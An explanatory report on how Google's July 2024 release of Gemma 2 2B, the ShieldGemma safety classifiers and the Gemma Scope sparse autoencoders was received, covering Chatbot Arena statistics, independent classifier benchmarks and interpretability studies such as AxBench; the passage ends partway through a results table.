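# How Google's July 2024 release of Gemma 2 2B, ShieldGemma and Gemma Scope was received

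## What Google released, and how the press and developers judged Gemma 2 2B

Gemma is a family of language models that Google publishes with open weights, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters, the numbers that determine how a model responds to text. The training data and code may stay private, and the licence may restrict use. Google released the first Gemma models in February 2024 and a second generation, Gemma 2, in June, in sizes of 9 billion and 27 billion parameters. On 31 July 2024 it expanded Gemma 2 with a small model (Gemma 2 2B), a set of content filters (ShieldGemma) and a set of research tools (Gemma Scope).

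Gemma 2 2B writes and analyses text, and it is small enough to run on a laptop. It has about 2.6 billion parameters, more than its name suggests, according to Google's technical report, *Gemma 2* (Gemma Team, 2024). Of these, 590 million serve only to convert its vocabulary of some 256,000 tokens (words and pieces of words) into numbers. Google trained it on 2 trillion tokens of mainly English text and released a base model, which continues whatever text it receives, and an instruction-tuned model, which answers requests.

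ShieldGemma is a set of safety classifiers, models that judge whether a prompt or a response breaks a stated content policy. Google built them on Gemma 2 in three sizes to detect hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content. A developer can use one to screen what users type to a chatbot or what the chatbot replies. The chatbot need not be a Gemma model, and Gemma 2 2B runs equally well without ShieldGemma.

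Gemma Scope is a set of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for people who study what happens inside a model. Each autoencoder is a network that rewrites a model's internal activations as a combination of a few items from a large learned dictionary. The set covers every layer of the 2B and 9B models. Researchers can download it or explore part of it on Neuronpedia, a website with interactive demonstrations.

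### Google's claims

Four Google employees signed the announcement, *Smaller, Safer, More Transparent* (Nanda, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024). They called the ShieldGemma classifiers "industry-leading" and promised "unprecedented transparency" from Gemma Scope. They claimed that Gemma 2 2B had "built-in safety advancements" and performed best among open models of its size. Most of the press picked up their claim that the model "surpasses all GPT-3.5 models on the Chatbot Arena". GPT-3.5 is the OpenAI model family behind the original ChatGPT.

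Google's own measurements only partly support calling Gemma 2 2B "safer". The Gemma Team had human raters compare its answers to a set of safety prompts with those of GPT-4o, then OpenAI's flagship. The raters preferred Gemma in 53% of cases and GPT-4o in 38%. On BBQ, a test of social bias, the score for ambiguous questions improved from 59 for the previous small Gemma to 83, but average toxicity on ToxiGen worsened from about 30 to 48.

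Google credited the model's quality to distillation, in which a small "student" model is trained to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". In ordinary training, a model learns to put all its probability on the token that actually came next in a passage. In distillation, the teacher supplies a probability for every possible next token, and the student learns to match all of these probabilities. For each context c, the student minimises the sum, over all tokens x, of −P_T(x | c) · log P_S(x | c), where P_T is the teacher's probability and P_S the student's. If the teacher gives "sofa" almost the same probability as "mat", the student learns that too, and so learns more from each token of text.

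The best evidence for the method is a controlled comparison in which the Gemma Team trained two 2B models on 500 billion tokens each, one with a 7B teacher and one without. The model trained with the teacher averaged 67.7 over three benchmarks, against 60.3 for the other. The team also points out that Gemma 2 2B beats the first 2B Gemma despite training on fewer tokens (2 trillion against 3 trillion), but this comparison is weaker because the architecture also changed.

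### What a 13-point lead means

Chatbot Arena was a public leaderboard, run at the time by the research organisation LMSYS. Simon Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, describes the procedure: a visitor types a prompt, two randomly chosen anonymous models answer, and the visitor picks the better answer. LMSYS turned these votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives every chatbot a single number R and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the difference:

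P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

The published ratings are the ones that best fit all the recorded votes. A plain average of win rates would be simpler, but *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) explains that it would ignore the strength of each model's opponents and require every model to be compared with every other.

On launch day, LMSYS reported scores of 1130 for Gemma 2 2B and 1117 for GPT-3.5-Turbo-0613, a version from June 2023. With a 13-point lead, Gemma should win about 51.9% of votes between the two, or 1/(1 + 10^(−13/400)). The technical report lists Gemma's score as 1126, and the trade site SiliconANGLE, in *Google's lightweight Gemma LLMs get smaller* (2024), printed that score next to a different, weaker version of GPT-3.5. The first row below uses the scores VentureBeat published.

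| Where the scores appeared | Gemma 2 2B | GPT-3.5-Turbo version | Lead | Predicted share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VentureBeat | 1130 | 1117 (0613) | 13 | 51.9% |
| Gemma Team | 1126 | 1116 (0613) | 10 | 51.4% |
| SiliconANGLE | 1126 | 1106 (0314) | 20 | 52.9% |

Google printed a margin of plus or minus 10 points under its chart. Gemma's 13-point lead over GPT-3.5 could therefore be anywhere from 3 to 23 points, or 50.4% to 53.3% of votes, without accounting for error in the GPT-3.5 score. In the technical report, Gemma's 95% interval (1116 to 1136) overlaps with GPT-3.5's (1112 to 1119). Gemma is ahead in every set of figures, so "surpasses" describes the ranking accurately, though "about level with" would better describe the evidence.

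Comparing Gemma 2 2B with GPT-3.5 also made it look stronger. By July 2024 OpenAI had a newer inexpensive model, GPT-4o mini, which the Gemma Team list with a rating of 1279. By the same formula, Gemma 2 2B would win about 29% of votes against it. Even so, it was a real achievement in mid-2024 for a model that fits on a laptop to match the models that had made chatbots famous.

### Launch coverage

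VentureBeat gave the strongest praise in its own voice, writing that the model "rivals industry leaders", calling the result a breakthrough, and saying it challenged the prevailing wisdom that larger models perform better. It reasonably credited the Arena score to independent testing by LMSYS, and attributed only the scores for general knowledge (56.1 on the MMLU exam) and programming (36.6 on MBPP) to Google. It called these scores significant improvements on the previous model, which is generous for programming. In the Gemma Team's comparison of the old and new base models, MBPP rises from 29.2 to 30.2, and HumanEval, another programming test, falls from 22.0 to 20.1. VentureBeat also called the model multilingual, although its makers had trained it mainly on English and had not aimed for strong performance in other languages. The article mentions neither ShieldGemma nor Gemma Scope.

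SiliconANGLE made many of the same points but attributed more of them to Google. It reported Google as saying that the work could help shift AI companies from building ever-larger models to refining existing ones. Google's announcement contains no such remark, though VentureBeat made almost the same prediction without attributing it to Google. Both outlets also said that the models Gemma 2 2B beat were about ten times larger. OpenAI has never published the size of GPT-3.5-Turbo, so for that model the ratio is a guess. SiliconANGLE called Gemma 2 2B the most important of the three releases. It gave the safety tools a paragraph each and also quoted Google about Gemma Scope.

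The Next Web was the most careful about attribution. Its *Google DeepMind launches 2B parameter Gemma 2 model* (2024) used "DeepMind says" for the good results and "claims" for the lead over GPT-3.5. It printed no scores and gave a good part of its length to a separate section on ShieldGemma and Gemma Scope. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind's new Gemma 2 model outperforms larger LLMs with fewer parameters* also attributed the Arena claim to Google and described both tools. In its own voice, it called the performance impressive and singled out the win over Meta's Llama 2 70B, "which has 35 times more parameters", though the ratio is closer to 27 because Gemma has 2.6 billion parameters.

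TechCrunch was somewhat skeptical of the announcement. Its story, which the hardware site APH Networks reposted as *Google releases new 'open' AI models with a focus on safety*, put "open" in quotation marks and called Google's three adjectives "a bold claim, to be sure". ETCentric's trade round-up, *Latest Gemma 2 Models Emphasize Security and Performance*, covered both the model's performance and the safety tools, taking the Arena scores from VentureBeat and the account of the tools from TechCrunch.

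VentureBeat, SiliconANGLE, The Next Web and The Decoder covered the release without trying the safety tools or quoting anyone outside Google about them. Their coverage is good evidence of what caught reporters' attention that day, but not of whether the claims of "safer" and "more transparent" were true.

### Developers' reactions

Developers discussed the release mostly on Discord, Twitter and Reddit. AI News, a newsletter that summarizes such discussions, covered the first day in *Gemma 2 2B + Scope + Shield* (2024) and the next in *Rombach et al* (2024). A language model wrote its Twitter recaps, so they are less reliable than direct quotations. One recap attributes fine-tuning at twice the speed with 65% less memory to Gemma 2 2B itself, but the original post, from the software company Unsloth, attributes those savings to Unsloth's own tool.

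Many of the quoted reactions were enthusiastic. "What a time to be alive", wrote a member of the Discord run by the AI researcher Nathan Lambert. Philipp Schmid, who posts regularly about open models, called the Arena score wild. François Chollet, who worked for Google at the time, rated Gemma 2 2B the best model for its size. Others expressed doubts within hours. Another member of Lambert's Discord wrote that "distillation is stronk but not that stronk", and members of the Discord run by Nous Research, a group that builds open models, questioned whether such benchmarks were reliable at all.

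The developer who posts as Teknium1 supported the doubt with figures reported by AI News. They showed Gemma 2 2B beating GPT-3.5-Turbo on the Arena but scoring 50 on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across dozens of subjects, compared with GPT-3.5-Turbo's 70. Google's own MMLU results are slightly higher (52.2 for the base model, 56.1 after instruction tuning), but most of the gap remains. The technical report shows a similar mismatch. Gemma 2 2B scores 12 points above Mixtral 8x7B on the Arena, but its base model averages 50.0 on eight standard benchmarks, compared with 61.0 for Mistral 7B, a much smaller model from Mixtral's developer.

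Part of the explanation is what the model is good at. AI News summed it up as "terrible at MATH but very strong on IFEval". Hugging Face, which hosts most downloadable models, published the benchmark scores in its launch-day post, *Google releases Gemma 2 2B, ShieldGemma and Gemma Scope*. IFEval tests whether a model follows checkable instructions, such as a word limit. The instruction-tuned Gemma scored 56.7 on it, against 33.7 for Alibaba's Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct and 27.4 for Microsoft's Phi-2. On MATH Hard, a set of difficult competition problems, Gemma scored 0.1, against 5.8 for Qwen and 2.4 for Phi-2. A model that follows instructions well will probably win votes from visitors who seldom ask competition math questions.

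The score of 0.1 may overstate the model's weakness. Gemma's base version scored 2.9 on the same problems, and instruction tuning seldom removes an ability entirely, so some of the drop may come from answers in a format the automatic marking could not read. But 2.9 is still very low, and the Gemma Team report that the base model scored 24.3 on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, against 45.7 for Meta's Llama 3 8B.

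On r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum about running models on one's own machine, the launch thread collected 143 points and 30 comments, according to AI News. Interest was moderate compared with the 562 points that the same digest reported for a picture comparing OpenAI's releases with open ones. Another thread compared small models on medical questions without extra training, and Microsoft's Phi-3 averaged 68.9% to Gemma's 59.2%. Commenters suspected that this was the 3.8-billion-parameter version of Phi-3, which would make it nearly 50% larger than Gemma.

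Others cared more about the model's uses than its rank. Hugging Face recommended it as an assistant to the 27B Gemma. The small model drafts the next few tokens, and the large one checks them in a single pass and keeps those it would have generated itself. This produces text up to three times faster with no loss of quality. Small open models have since improved a great deal. Willison (2026) describes Google's Gemma 4, released in April 2026, whose 2B-class version is a reasoning model that accepts images and transcribed a voice memo for him with two small errors.

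### Did Google tune the model for the Arena?

The programmer Nils Durner, in *Gemma-2*, had raised a more specific objection to the larger Gemma 2 models. He had noticed in the technical report that Google trained them on a million prompts from the Arena's operators. He argued that climbing the leaderboard this way was better described as "dressing up" than as outpacing older models. He thought the strategy was smart, did not accuse Google of cheating, and suspected that OpenAI had done something similar with GPT-4o. He worried mainly that leaderboards would lose their meaning as more companies did it.

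The Gemma Team confirm in their report that they used "the prompts, but not the answers" from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations that LMSYS gathered from its websites. They describe one post-training recipe for the whole Gemma 2 family and make no exception for the 2B model, so the objection very likely applies to it too. Google used the prompts at two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to reproduce answers that mostly came from the larger teacher model. In the reinforcement learning that followed, it generated its own answers to the same prompts, and a reward model that Google had oriented towards conversation scored them.

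It is hard to say how much this helped. LMSYS-Chat-1M was one part of a mixture, and Google filtered its data, so the number of prompts used may be well below a million. Arena visitors write new prompts every day, so a model cannot simply memorise the test, but it can learn what kinds of things they ask and what style of answer suits them. That is a legitimate skill in a chatbot, but it would raise an Arena rating more than a mathematics score, and Gemma 2 2B's results fit that pattern. GPT-3.5-Turbo-0613 was not trained on this dataset, which LMSYS published three months after OpenAI fixed that version.

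### The 2025 dispute over the leaderboard

In April 2025 Singh and colleagues published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, which gave stronger evidence for the wider worry about Arena scores. They analysed 2 million Arena votes on 243 models from 42 providers, covering January 2024 to April 2025. A few large companies, including Google, had tested unreleased models on the Arena in private and could choose which ones to make public. Meta tested 27 private variants in the run-up to its Llama 4 release. This practice inflates scores because every rating contains some random error, so a company that publishes the best of many similar variants tends to pick one whose error raised its score. The paper later appeared at NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, with the finding about 27 variants still in its abstract.

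Access to data was also uneven. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google had received 19.2% of all Arena data through its models' contests, and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together accounted for 29.7%. To test how much Arena data helps, they trained a model on mixtures containing different shares of it. As the share rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of Arena-like prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Several of the researchers disclose in the paper that they work for Cohere, which competes with Google and felt the Arena had treated it poorly.

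The leaderboard's operators, by then called LMArena, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. They wrote that their policy on private testing had been public since March 2024 and was open to every provider. They objected that the 112% figure did not measure results on the Arena itself, because it came from 500 fixed prompts with a language model as judge. That is a sound objection to the size of the effect, but it does not refute the more general point that training on Arena data teaches a model to do well on Arena-like prompts. On private testing, LMArena calculated that picking the best of 50 variants adds only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and that the advantage shrinks to nothing as new votes arrive.

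Eleven points is small in a ranking that spans hundreds, but it is nearly all of Gemma 2 2B's lead over GPT-3.5-Turbo-0613. Singh and colleagues had entered the same model twice and received ratings of 1069 and 1054. LMArena replied that this gap was unremarkable because each rating had a margin of error of around 20 points or more. Gemma's margin of error was about half that, but its lead was smaller than the 15-point gap between the two copies.

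Google tested Gemma 2 2B on the Arena before release under the alias "guava-chatbot", according to a launch-day LMSYS post preserved by AI News. One alias is far fewer than fifty variants, and a single private test gives no selection advantage. LMArena has since promised to mark a score as provisional until 2,000 new votes come in if the provider tested more than ten models in parallel before release. The leaderboard had no such label in July 2024, and visitors could not tell how many other candidates Google had tried.

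## How well ShieldGemma detects harmful content

Google's announcement called ShieldGemma "industry-leading" and included an endorsement from Rebecca Weiss, executive director of MLCommons, an industry consortium that develops AI benchmarks. She welcomed Google's investment in safety classifiers and wrote that the whole industry would need to do the same, but she did not comment on how well ShieldGemma worked. Several research groups have since tested it, with very different results. On the same test data, Google scored the smallest ShieldGemma at 0.81 out of 1 and IBM scored it at 0.25, mostly because the two companies ran it differently.

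### How the classifier works

ShieldGemma receives a text and one written policy, such as a short definition of hate speech, and a question asking whether the text violates the policy. It is a language model and could write out an answer, but a developer needs only the probabilities it gives to "Yes" and "No" as the first token. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *ShieldGemma*, convert these into a violation score:

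score = (exp(LL(Yes)/T) + α) / (exp(LL(Yes)/T) + exp(LL(No)/T) + 2α)

LL is the logarithm of a token's probability, and T and α are settings that make the scores more or less extreme. Google's tests used T = 1 and α = 0, which reduces the formula to:

score = P(Yes) / (P(Yes) + P(No))

If the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.3 and "No" 0.6, with the rest spread over other words, the score is 0.33. The developer chooses a threshold and blocks any text that scores above it. To check for several harms, the developer runs the model once for each policy and can take the highest score as the overall result.

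Google trained the model on four target harms: hate speech, harassment, sexually explicit content and dangerous content, which includes instructions for suicide or for building weapons. It also trained the model on violence and profanity, but did not report separate results for those two.

ShieldGemma's training data is mostly synthetic. Google's Gemini model listed harmful topics and common uses of a chatbot, and language models then wrote prompts and responses that combined them. One combination (chefs, stereotypes, a report, hate speech) produced a request for a report on how hot-headed and bossy head chefs are. Google generated 120,000 examples this way and added 14,000 from a public collection of conversations by the AI company Anthropic. It kept 15,000, favouring texts that an earlier Gemma model found hard to classify while selecting different kinds of text. Three people labelled each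 example, and Google used the majority label. It used 10,500 examples for training and 4,500 for testing. To make the model treat groups alike, Google also added copies of training examples with identity terms swapped, such as one nationality for another.

### How to read the scores

Suppose 20 of 100 messages are harmful. With a threshold of 0.5, a classifier flags 10 messages, and 9 of them are harmful. Its precision, the share of flagged messages that are harmful, is 90%. Its recall, the share of harmful messages that it flags, is 45%. If the developer lowers the threshold to 0.2, the classifier might flag 24 messages, 16 of them harmful. Precision would fall to 67% and recall would rise to 80%.

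F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). In this example, it rises from 0.60 to 0.73 although the classifier has not changed. "Optimal F1" is the highest F1 at any threshold.

Two other measures do not depend on a threshold. The precision-recall area summarises precision across all levels of recall. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a random harmful item scores higher than a random harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5.

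### Google's results

Zeng and colleagues tested ShieldGemma on two public datasets. OpenAI Moderation contains 1,680 texts from the web, labelled for eight kinds of harm, and ToxicChat contains about 10,000 prompts that people typed into a chatbot. On average, the 9B model's area under the precision-recall curve was 10.8 points higher than that of Llama Guard 1, Meta's first safety classifier. Its F1 score was 4.3 points higher than that of WildGuard, an open classifier from the Allen Institute for AI.

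The lead over WildGuard comes entirely from the OpenAI data, where the 9B model scored 0.821 and WildGuard 0.721. On ToxicChat, WildGuard scored 0.708, slightly ahead of the 2B model (0.704) and the 9B model (0.694). Google's researchers nevertheless wrote that all three sizes outperformed every competitor.

The comparison also favoured ShieldGemma because Google reported the model's optimal F1, using the threshold that worked best on the test data. WildGuard answers only yes or no, so it had no threshold to optimise. A developer has to choose a threshold before the messages arrive and will usually get a somewhat lower score. Google also took some competitors' scores from earlier papers instead of running those models itself.

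On Google's own test set, the 9B ShieldGemma model scored 0.828 on prompts and 0.753 on responses, against 0.810 and 0.713 for OpenAI's GPT-4. ShieldGemma was trained on very similar examples, as Zeng and colleagues acknowledge, while GPT-4 was not. On the same test set, the 9B and 27B models beat the 2B model by less than 2% on average at detecting individual harms, so a developer with little computing power loses little performance by choosing the smallest.

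### Why IBM's scores were so much lower

In December 2024, IBM's *Granite Guardian* (Padhi, Nagireddy et al., 2024) reported far worse results for ShieldGemma. On eight public datasets combined, the three sizes of ShieldGemma had recall of 0.26 to 0.30 and precision of 0.85 to 0.89. They were usually right when they flagged something, but they missed about seven in ten harmful items. IBM was presenting a rival product, also called Granite Guardian, whose 8B version had recall of 0.74 and precision of 0.78.

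The two companies' results differ most on the OpenAI Moderation data, where the 2B model's F1 score falls from 0.812 to 0.245. The fall on ToxicChat is similar.

| F1 score | OpenAI data, Zeng and colleagues | OpenAI data, Padhi and colleagues | ToxicChat, Zeng and colleagues | ToxicChat, Padhi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0.812 | 0.245 | 0.704 | 0.181 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 0.821 | 0.234 | 0.694 | 0.181 |
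| ShieldGemma 27B | 0.805 | 0.227 | 0.729 | 0.177 |
| Llama Guard 1 | 0.758 | 0.755 | 0.616 | 0.596 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.761 | 0.758 | 0.471 | 0.472 |

The Llama Guard scores barely change between the papers, so differences in the data cannot explain much of the fall in ShieldGemma's scores. The two companies ran ShieldGemma differently.

One difference was the policy each company gave ShieldGemma. For the OpenAI data, Google gave it OpenAI's own definition of each harm in turn and combined the scores. IBM gave it only the "Dangerous Content" policy for every dataset, although the OpenAI data also includes sexual content, hate and harassment. If the policy covers only danger to oneself or others, "No" is the right answer for a sexually explicit story, but IBM counted that answer as a miss. IBM tested Llama Guard with that model's default prompt, which lists all of its harm categories, so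 Llama Guard had an easier task.

The other difference was the threshold. IBM counted whichever word the model produced, "Yes" or "No", which amounts to a fixed threshold of 0.5. This mattered a lot on ToxicChat, where IBM found that the 27B ShieldGemma had a slightly higher AUC than the 8B Llama Guard 3 (0.880 against 0.865) but a much lower F1 (0.177 against 0.542). ShieldGemma ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones about as well, but it gave too few of the harmful ones a score above 0.5. On Nvidia's Aegis test set, the same model had the second-best AUC of the nine classifiers and the worst F1.

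A better threshold would not have closed the whole gap. On the OpenAI data, the 2B model's AUC was 0.709, compared with 0.917 for Llama Guard 1. Over all eight datasets, ShieldGemma's AUC ranged from 0.748 to 0.772, and Llama Guard's from 0.796 to 0.841. The single policy probably lowered ShieldGemma's scores too, so it might not trail Llama Guard with all its policies in use. IBM's results are better evidence of how ShieldGemma performs when a developer applies one policy and leaves the threshold at 0.5.

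### A test of 14 classifiers

*Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, made a larger comparison of 14 classifiers on 79,331 English prompts. The researchers work at Domyn, which had no classifier of its own in the test. The 2B ShieldGemma ranked 11th by recall, catching 45.5% of the harmful prompts, compared with 84.0% for the leader, Alibaba's Qwen Guard. ShieldGemma did better than two newer and much larger models, Meta's Llama Guard 4 (33.3%) and OpenAI's GPT-OSS Safeguard (24.9%).

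ShieldGemma's recall varied greatly with the type of harm:

| Type of harm | Recall, ShieldGemma 2B |
|---|---|
| Suicide and self-harm | 96% |
| Violence | 70% |
| Hate speech | 65% |
| Sexual content | 64% |
| Health misinformation | 55% |
| Threats | 34% |
| Harassment | 17% |
| Profanity | 14% |

The self-harm figure is based on only 173 prompts. Harassment was one of Google's four target harms and profanity was not, which makes the 17% figure more damaging.

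The low overall score is partly due to the source of the test data. About 73% of the harmful prompts came from RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of web text that Harsh and colleagues labelled using automatic toxicity scores. ShieldGemma caught 38% of these prompts. It did much better on requests written to draw harmful answers from a chatbot, which are closer to what Google designed it to detect. It caught 82% of those in the HarmBench collection and 89% of those in StrongREJECT.

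Many of the items ShieldGemma missed were also only mildly toxic. The researchers counted web text as harmful if its toxicity score was above 0.5, then repeated the analysis with other cut-offs. From their totals, ShieldGemma's recall on the web text works out at about 27% with a cut-off of 0.3 and 54% with one of 0.7. But Qwen Guard caught 80% of the same web text at the 0.5 cut-off, so the difficulty of the data doesn't fully explain ShieldGemma's misses.

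The paper's figures on false alarms are less reliable. Its main results table gives ShieldGemma a precision of 82%, the highest of all 14 models, but its chart of correct and incorrect decisions implies about 68%. The table and chart give the same recall. Harsh and colleagues do not state which policy or policies they gave ShieldGemma, and IBM's results suggest that this choice could matter a lot.

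ShieldGemma also missed the top ten of GuardBench, a leaderboard that covers 40 datasets. IBM Research's *IBM’s safety checkers top a new AI benchmark* reports that only IBM, Nvidia and Meta had classifiers in the top ten.

### More favourable tests

ShieldGemma did better in *A Multi-Perspective Benchmark and Moderation Model for Evaluating Safety and Adversarial Robustness* (Machlovi, Saleki and colleagues, 2026), which combined 13 datasets into a benchmark called GuardEval. The benchmark covers hate speech, bias, medical safety and attempts to trick chatbots into breaking their rules. ShieldGemma had an F1 of 0.713 on GuardEval's prompts, ahead of OpenAI's moderation service (0.641), Llama Guard (0.614) and WildGuard (0.278). Only the researchers' own classifier scored higher, at 0.832, and they had trained it on data from the same collection. These scores average F1 over the harmful and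 harmless classes, so they are not directly comparable with Google's or IBM's.

Machlovi and colleagues left ShieldGemma out of their remaining tests because its scores were inconsistent and fell almost to zero when they put several policies into one prompt. Google had trained it to judge one policy at a time, so this was not the intended use. But developers could easily make the same mistake, because checking four policies separately means running the model four times on every message.

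ShieldGemma's best result is on medical questions. In *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,100 dangerous medical questions about subjects such as covert poisoning, lethal doses and chemical weapons. Many sounded as if they came from a doctor or a forensic scientist. The 2B ShieldGemma, with a threshold of 0.5, caught nearly all of them. The paper reports a recall of 98.5%, but the count printed beside it, 1,044 of 1,100, is 94.9%. OpenAI's moderation service caught 46%.

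The researchers also tested ShieldGemma as a filter that screens questions before they reach a chatbot. It cut the share of dangerous questions to which the chatbot Mistral 7B gave unsafe answers from 38.9% to 0.1%. However, the filter replaced almost every answer with a standard refusal, so users also lost safe advice that a good chatbot might have offered, such as how to get help for an overdose. On a scale of 0 to 100 for safe and helpful answers, Mistral's score fell from 65.3 to 1.3.

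These results fit the pattern in the test of 14 classifiers. ShieldGemma is good at recognising requests that could lead to physical harm, but much weaker on insults and swearing. The low scores in IBM's test don't clearly contradict this, because IBM asked ShieldGemma about danger but tested it on many other kinds of harm.

### Does it flag too much or too little?

In 2024 Google warned mainly about false alarms. Zeng and colleagues wrote that ShieldGemma's classifiers might interpret the policies too strictly and block helpful answers, and they advised developers to adjust the threshold. IBM and Domyn found instead that the classifiers missed most harmful items.

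ShieldGemma can both block harmless messages and miss harmful ones, depending on the messages and the settings. It blocked some harmless questions from a medical licensing exam, but Li and colleagues give two different rates, 5.3% and 1.3%. At the higher rate, a service for medical students would refuse about one legitimate question in 19. A forum that used the model to stop harassment would probably have more trouble with missed abuse than with blocked harmless messages.

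Google's advice to adjust the threshold is therefore sound, but following it takes work. Zeng and colleagues do not give the thresholds behind their optimal F1 scores, so developers cannot copy them. They need labelled messages from their own service, and have to decide how many false alarms to accept in return for catching more harm. Adjusting the threshold also won't help if the developer has left out the relevant policy.

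Google's researchers list other limits. The training prompts they generated were in English, and the model may miss harm that depends on cultural context. Its judgement may change when a text mentions a different identity group, even though its training included examples with the groups swapped. They warn developers not to use ShieldGemma as a chatbot, because it has had no additional safety training for conversation and could produce harmful text itself.

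### Use since the launch

Some of the clearest evidence that people used ShieldGemma comes from developers of other classifiers. IBM designed Granite Guardian's prompt to accept new definitions of harm, and Padhi and colleagues cite ShieldGemma as an influence on this design. Machlovi and colleagues considered ShieldGemma, found that it often gave low-confidence answers, and built their own classifier on Google's newer Gemma 3 instead.

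Researchers still use ShieldGemma for comparison. *TRACE*, a safety benchmark published in August 2026, includes the 2B and 9B models among 12 classifiers, five of them from 2025 or 2026. The paper lists ShieldGemma as not supporting user-defined categories of harm. Google's test on the OpenAI data suggests that it does, since ShieldGemma did well there using OpenAI's definitions.

In March 2025 Google released ShieldGemma 2, a 4B model based on Gemma 3. It checks images, not text, for sexually explicit, dangerous and violent content, so it does not replace the 2024 classifiers.

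## How researchers received and used Gemma Scope

Gemma Scope had a smaller audience than the model or the content filters. Google intended it for researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, and Nanda and colleagues promised them "unparalleled insight into our models' inner workings". Researchers quickly adopted the tools, but several of the best-known studies that used them found that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) do worse than much simpler methods. Less than eight months after the release, Google's own team cut back its research on SAEs.

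### How a sparse autoencoder works

When Gemma 2 2B processes a token, each layer passes on an activation, a list of 2,304 numbers. This list is hard to read directly because the model seems to represent far more concepts than the list has numbers, so each number contributes to many unrelated concepts. The items in an SAE's dictionary, called features, are meant to be easier to read. Ideally, each one corresponds to a single recognisable concept.

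Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, set out the calculation. The SAE encodes the activation x by computing a raw score for every feature:

z = W_enc · x + b_enc

It then sets low scores to zero. Each feature i has its own threshold θ_i, which the SAE learns during training:

f_i = z_i if z_i is above θ_i, and 0 otherwise

Finally, it reconstructs the activation. Every feature has a direction, which is itself a list of 2,304 numbers, and the SAE multiplies each active feature's direction by its score and adds up the results:

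x̂ = W_dec · f + b_dec

Suppose three features have raw scores of 0.9, 0.4 and 3.1, and thresholds of 1.0, 0.2 and 2.5. The first score is below its threshold, so it becomes zero, and the other two stay the same. The reconstruction is 0.4 times the second feature's direction plus 3.1 times the third's, plus a constant. This rule is called JumpReLU. The older ReLU rule removes only negative scores, so it would also have kept the 0.9.

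Training minimises the squared error of the reconstruction plus a penalty, λ, for each active feature. A higher λ gives fewer active features but less accurate reconstructions. Lieberum and colleagues replaced the model's activations with the reconstructions and measured how much worse the model became at predicting the next token. They acknowledge that researchers do not agree on how to measure the quality of an SAE.

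SAE training doesn't refer to human concepts, so the features have to be labelled afterwards. An illustrated guide to SAEs by Google PAIR, a Google research group, describes the usual method, which is to collect texts that activate a feature and ask a language model what they have in common. These automatic labels can be too narrow or wrong.

### What Google published and what it cost

The SAEs in Gemma Scope's main release have more than 30 million features between them, though many probably overlap. Google also published versions with different levels of sparsity, which bring the total to over 2,000 SAEs.

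| Gemma 2 model | Layers covered | Features per SAE |
|---|---|---|
| 2B | All 26 | 16,000 or 65,000; up to 1 million at three layers |
| 9B | All 42 | 16,000 or 131,000; up to 1 million at three layers |
| 27B | Three | 131,000 |
| 9B, instruction-tuned | Three | 16,000 or 131,000 |

Google trained SAEs at three places in every layer of the 2B and 9B base models: the attention step's output, the feed-forward step's output, and the running total that each layer passes to the next. Researchers need this kind of coverage to trace a calculation from one layer to another.

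Training Gemma Scope took more than 20% of the computing power that OpenAI used to train GPT-3. Google saved about 20 pebibytes of activations, enough to fill more than 20,000 one-terabyte drives. Activations from one place in one layer of the 9B model took up about 100 tebibytes. Generating the activations again would have cost at least ten times as much as storing them.

### Why researchers welcomed it

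Few university groups could have paid to train a suite of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) like Gemma Scope. Earlier SAE studies of modern language models had mostly covered one layer, and some of the most prominent, from Anthropic and OpenAI, used proprietary models that outsiders could not examine. Google released Gemma Scope under a Creative Commons licence that allows almost any use with attribution, which is more permissive than the licence for Gemma 2.

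In *Making LLMs Explainable*, the education company DeepLearning.AI called the coverage of every layer the main advance. VentureBeat, which had left Gemma Scope out of its launch-day story, covered it separately in *DeepMind's Gemma Scope peers under the hood of large language models*. In November 2024, MIT Technology Review introduced the tools to general readers in *Google DeepMind has a new way to look inside an AI's “mind”*. The article raised the concern that people might deploy AI in a field like medicine without knowing about critical flaws. It said autoencoders "could help" make AI better understood and easier to control, which was more a hope for the method than a result.

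Google DeepMind's *Exploring Gemma Scope* (2024), a demo on Neuronpedia, let newcomers try the tools without writing code. Neuronpedia also published labels for individual features, and researchers soon used these labels as test material.

The clearest praise from outside Google came from Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), a group based mainly at Stanford. In *AxBench*, they called Gemma Scope's SAEs "the best available" for Gemma models, but they also found SAEs uncompetitive at both tasks they tested. Many researchers were similarly glad to have the tools but doubtful about the method.

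### AxBench

Wu and colleagues drew concepts from Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma Scope features, taking 500 for each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and two in the 9B model. They tested how well different methods could detect each concept in a text and steer the model into writing about it. To steer with an SAE, they added a feature's direction to the model's activations while it answered an unrelated request.

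For the detection test, a language model wrote texts with and without each concept. Some of the texts without the concept were made deliberately tricky by using a related word in a different sense. In the steering test, a language model gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the request and reading fluently. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three grades, so a zero on any of them made the overall score zero.

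| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE, feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE, feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words | 0.914 | not tested |

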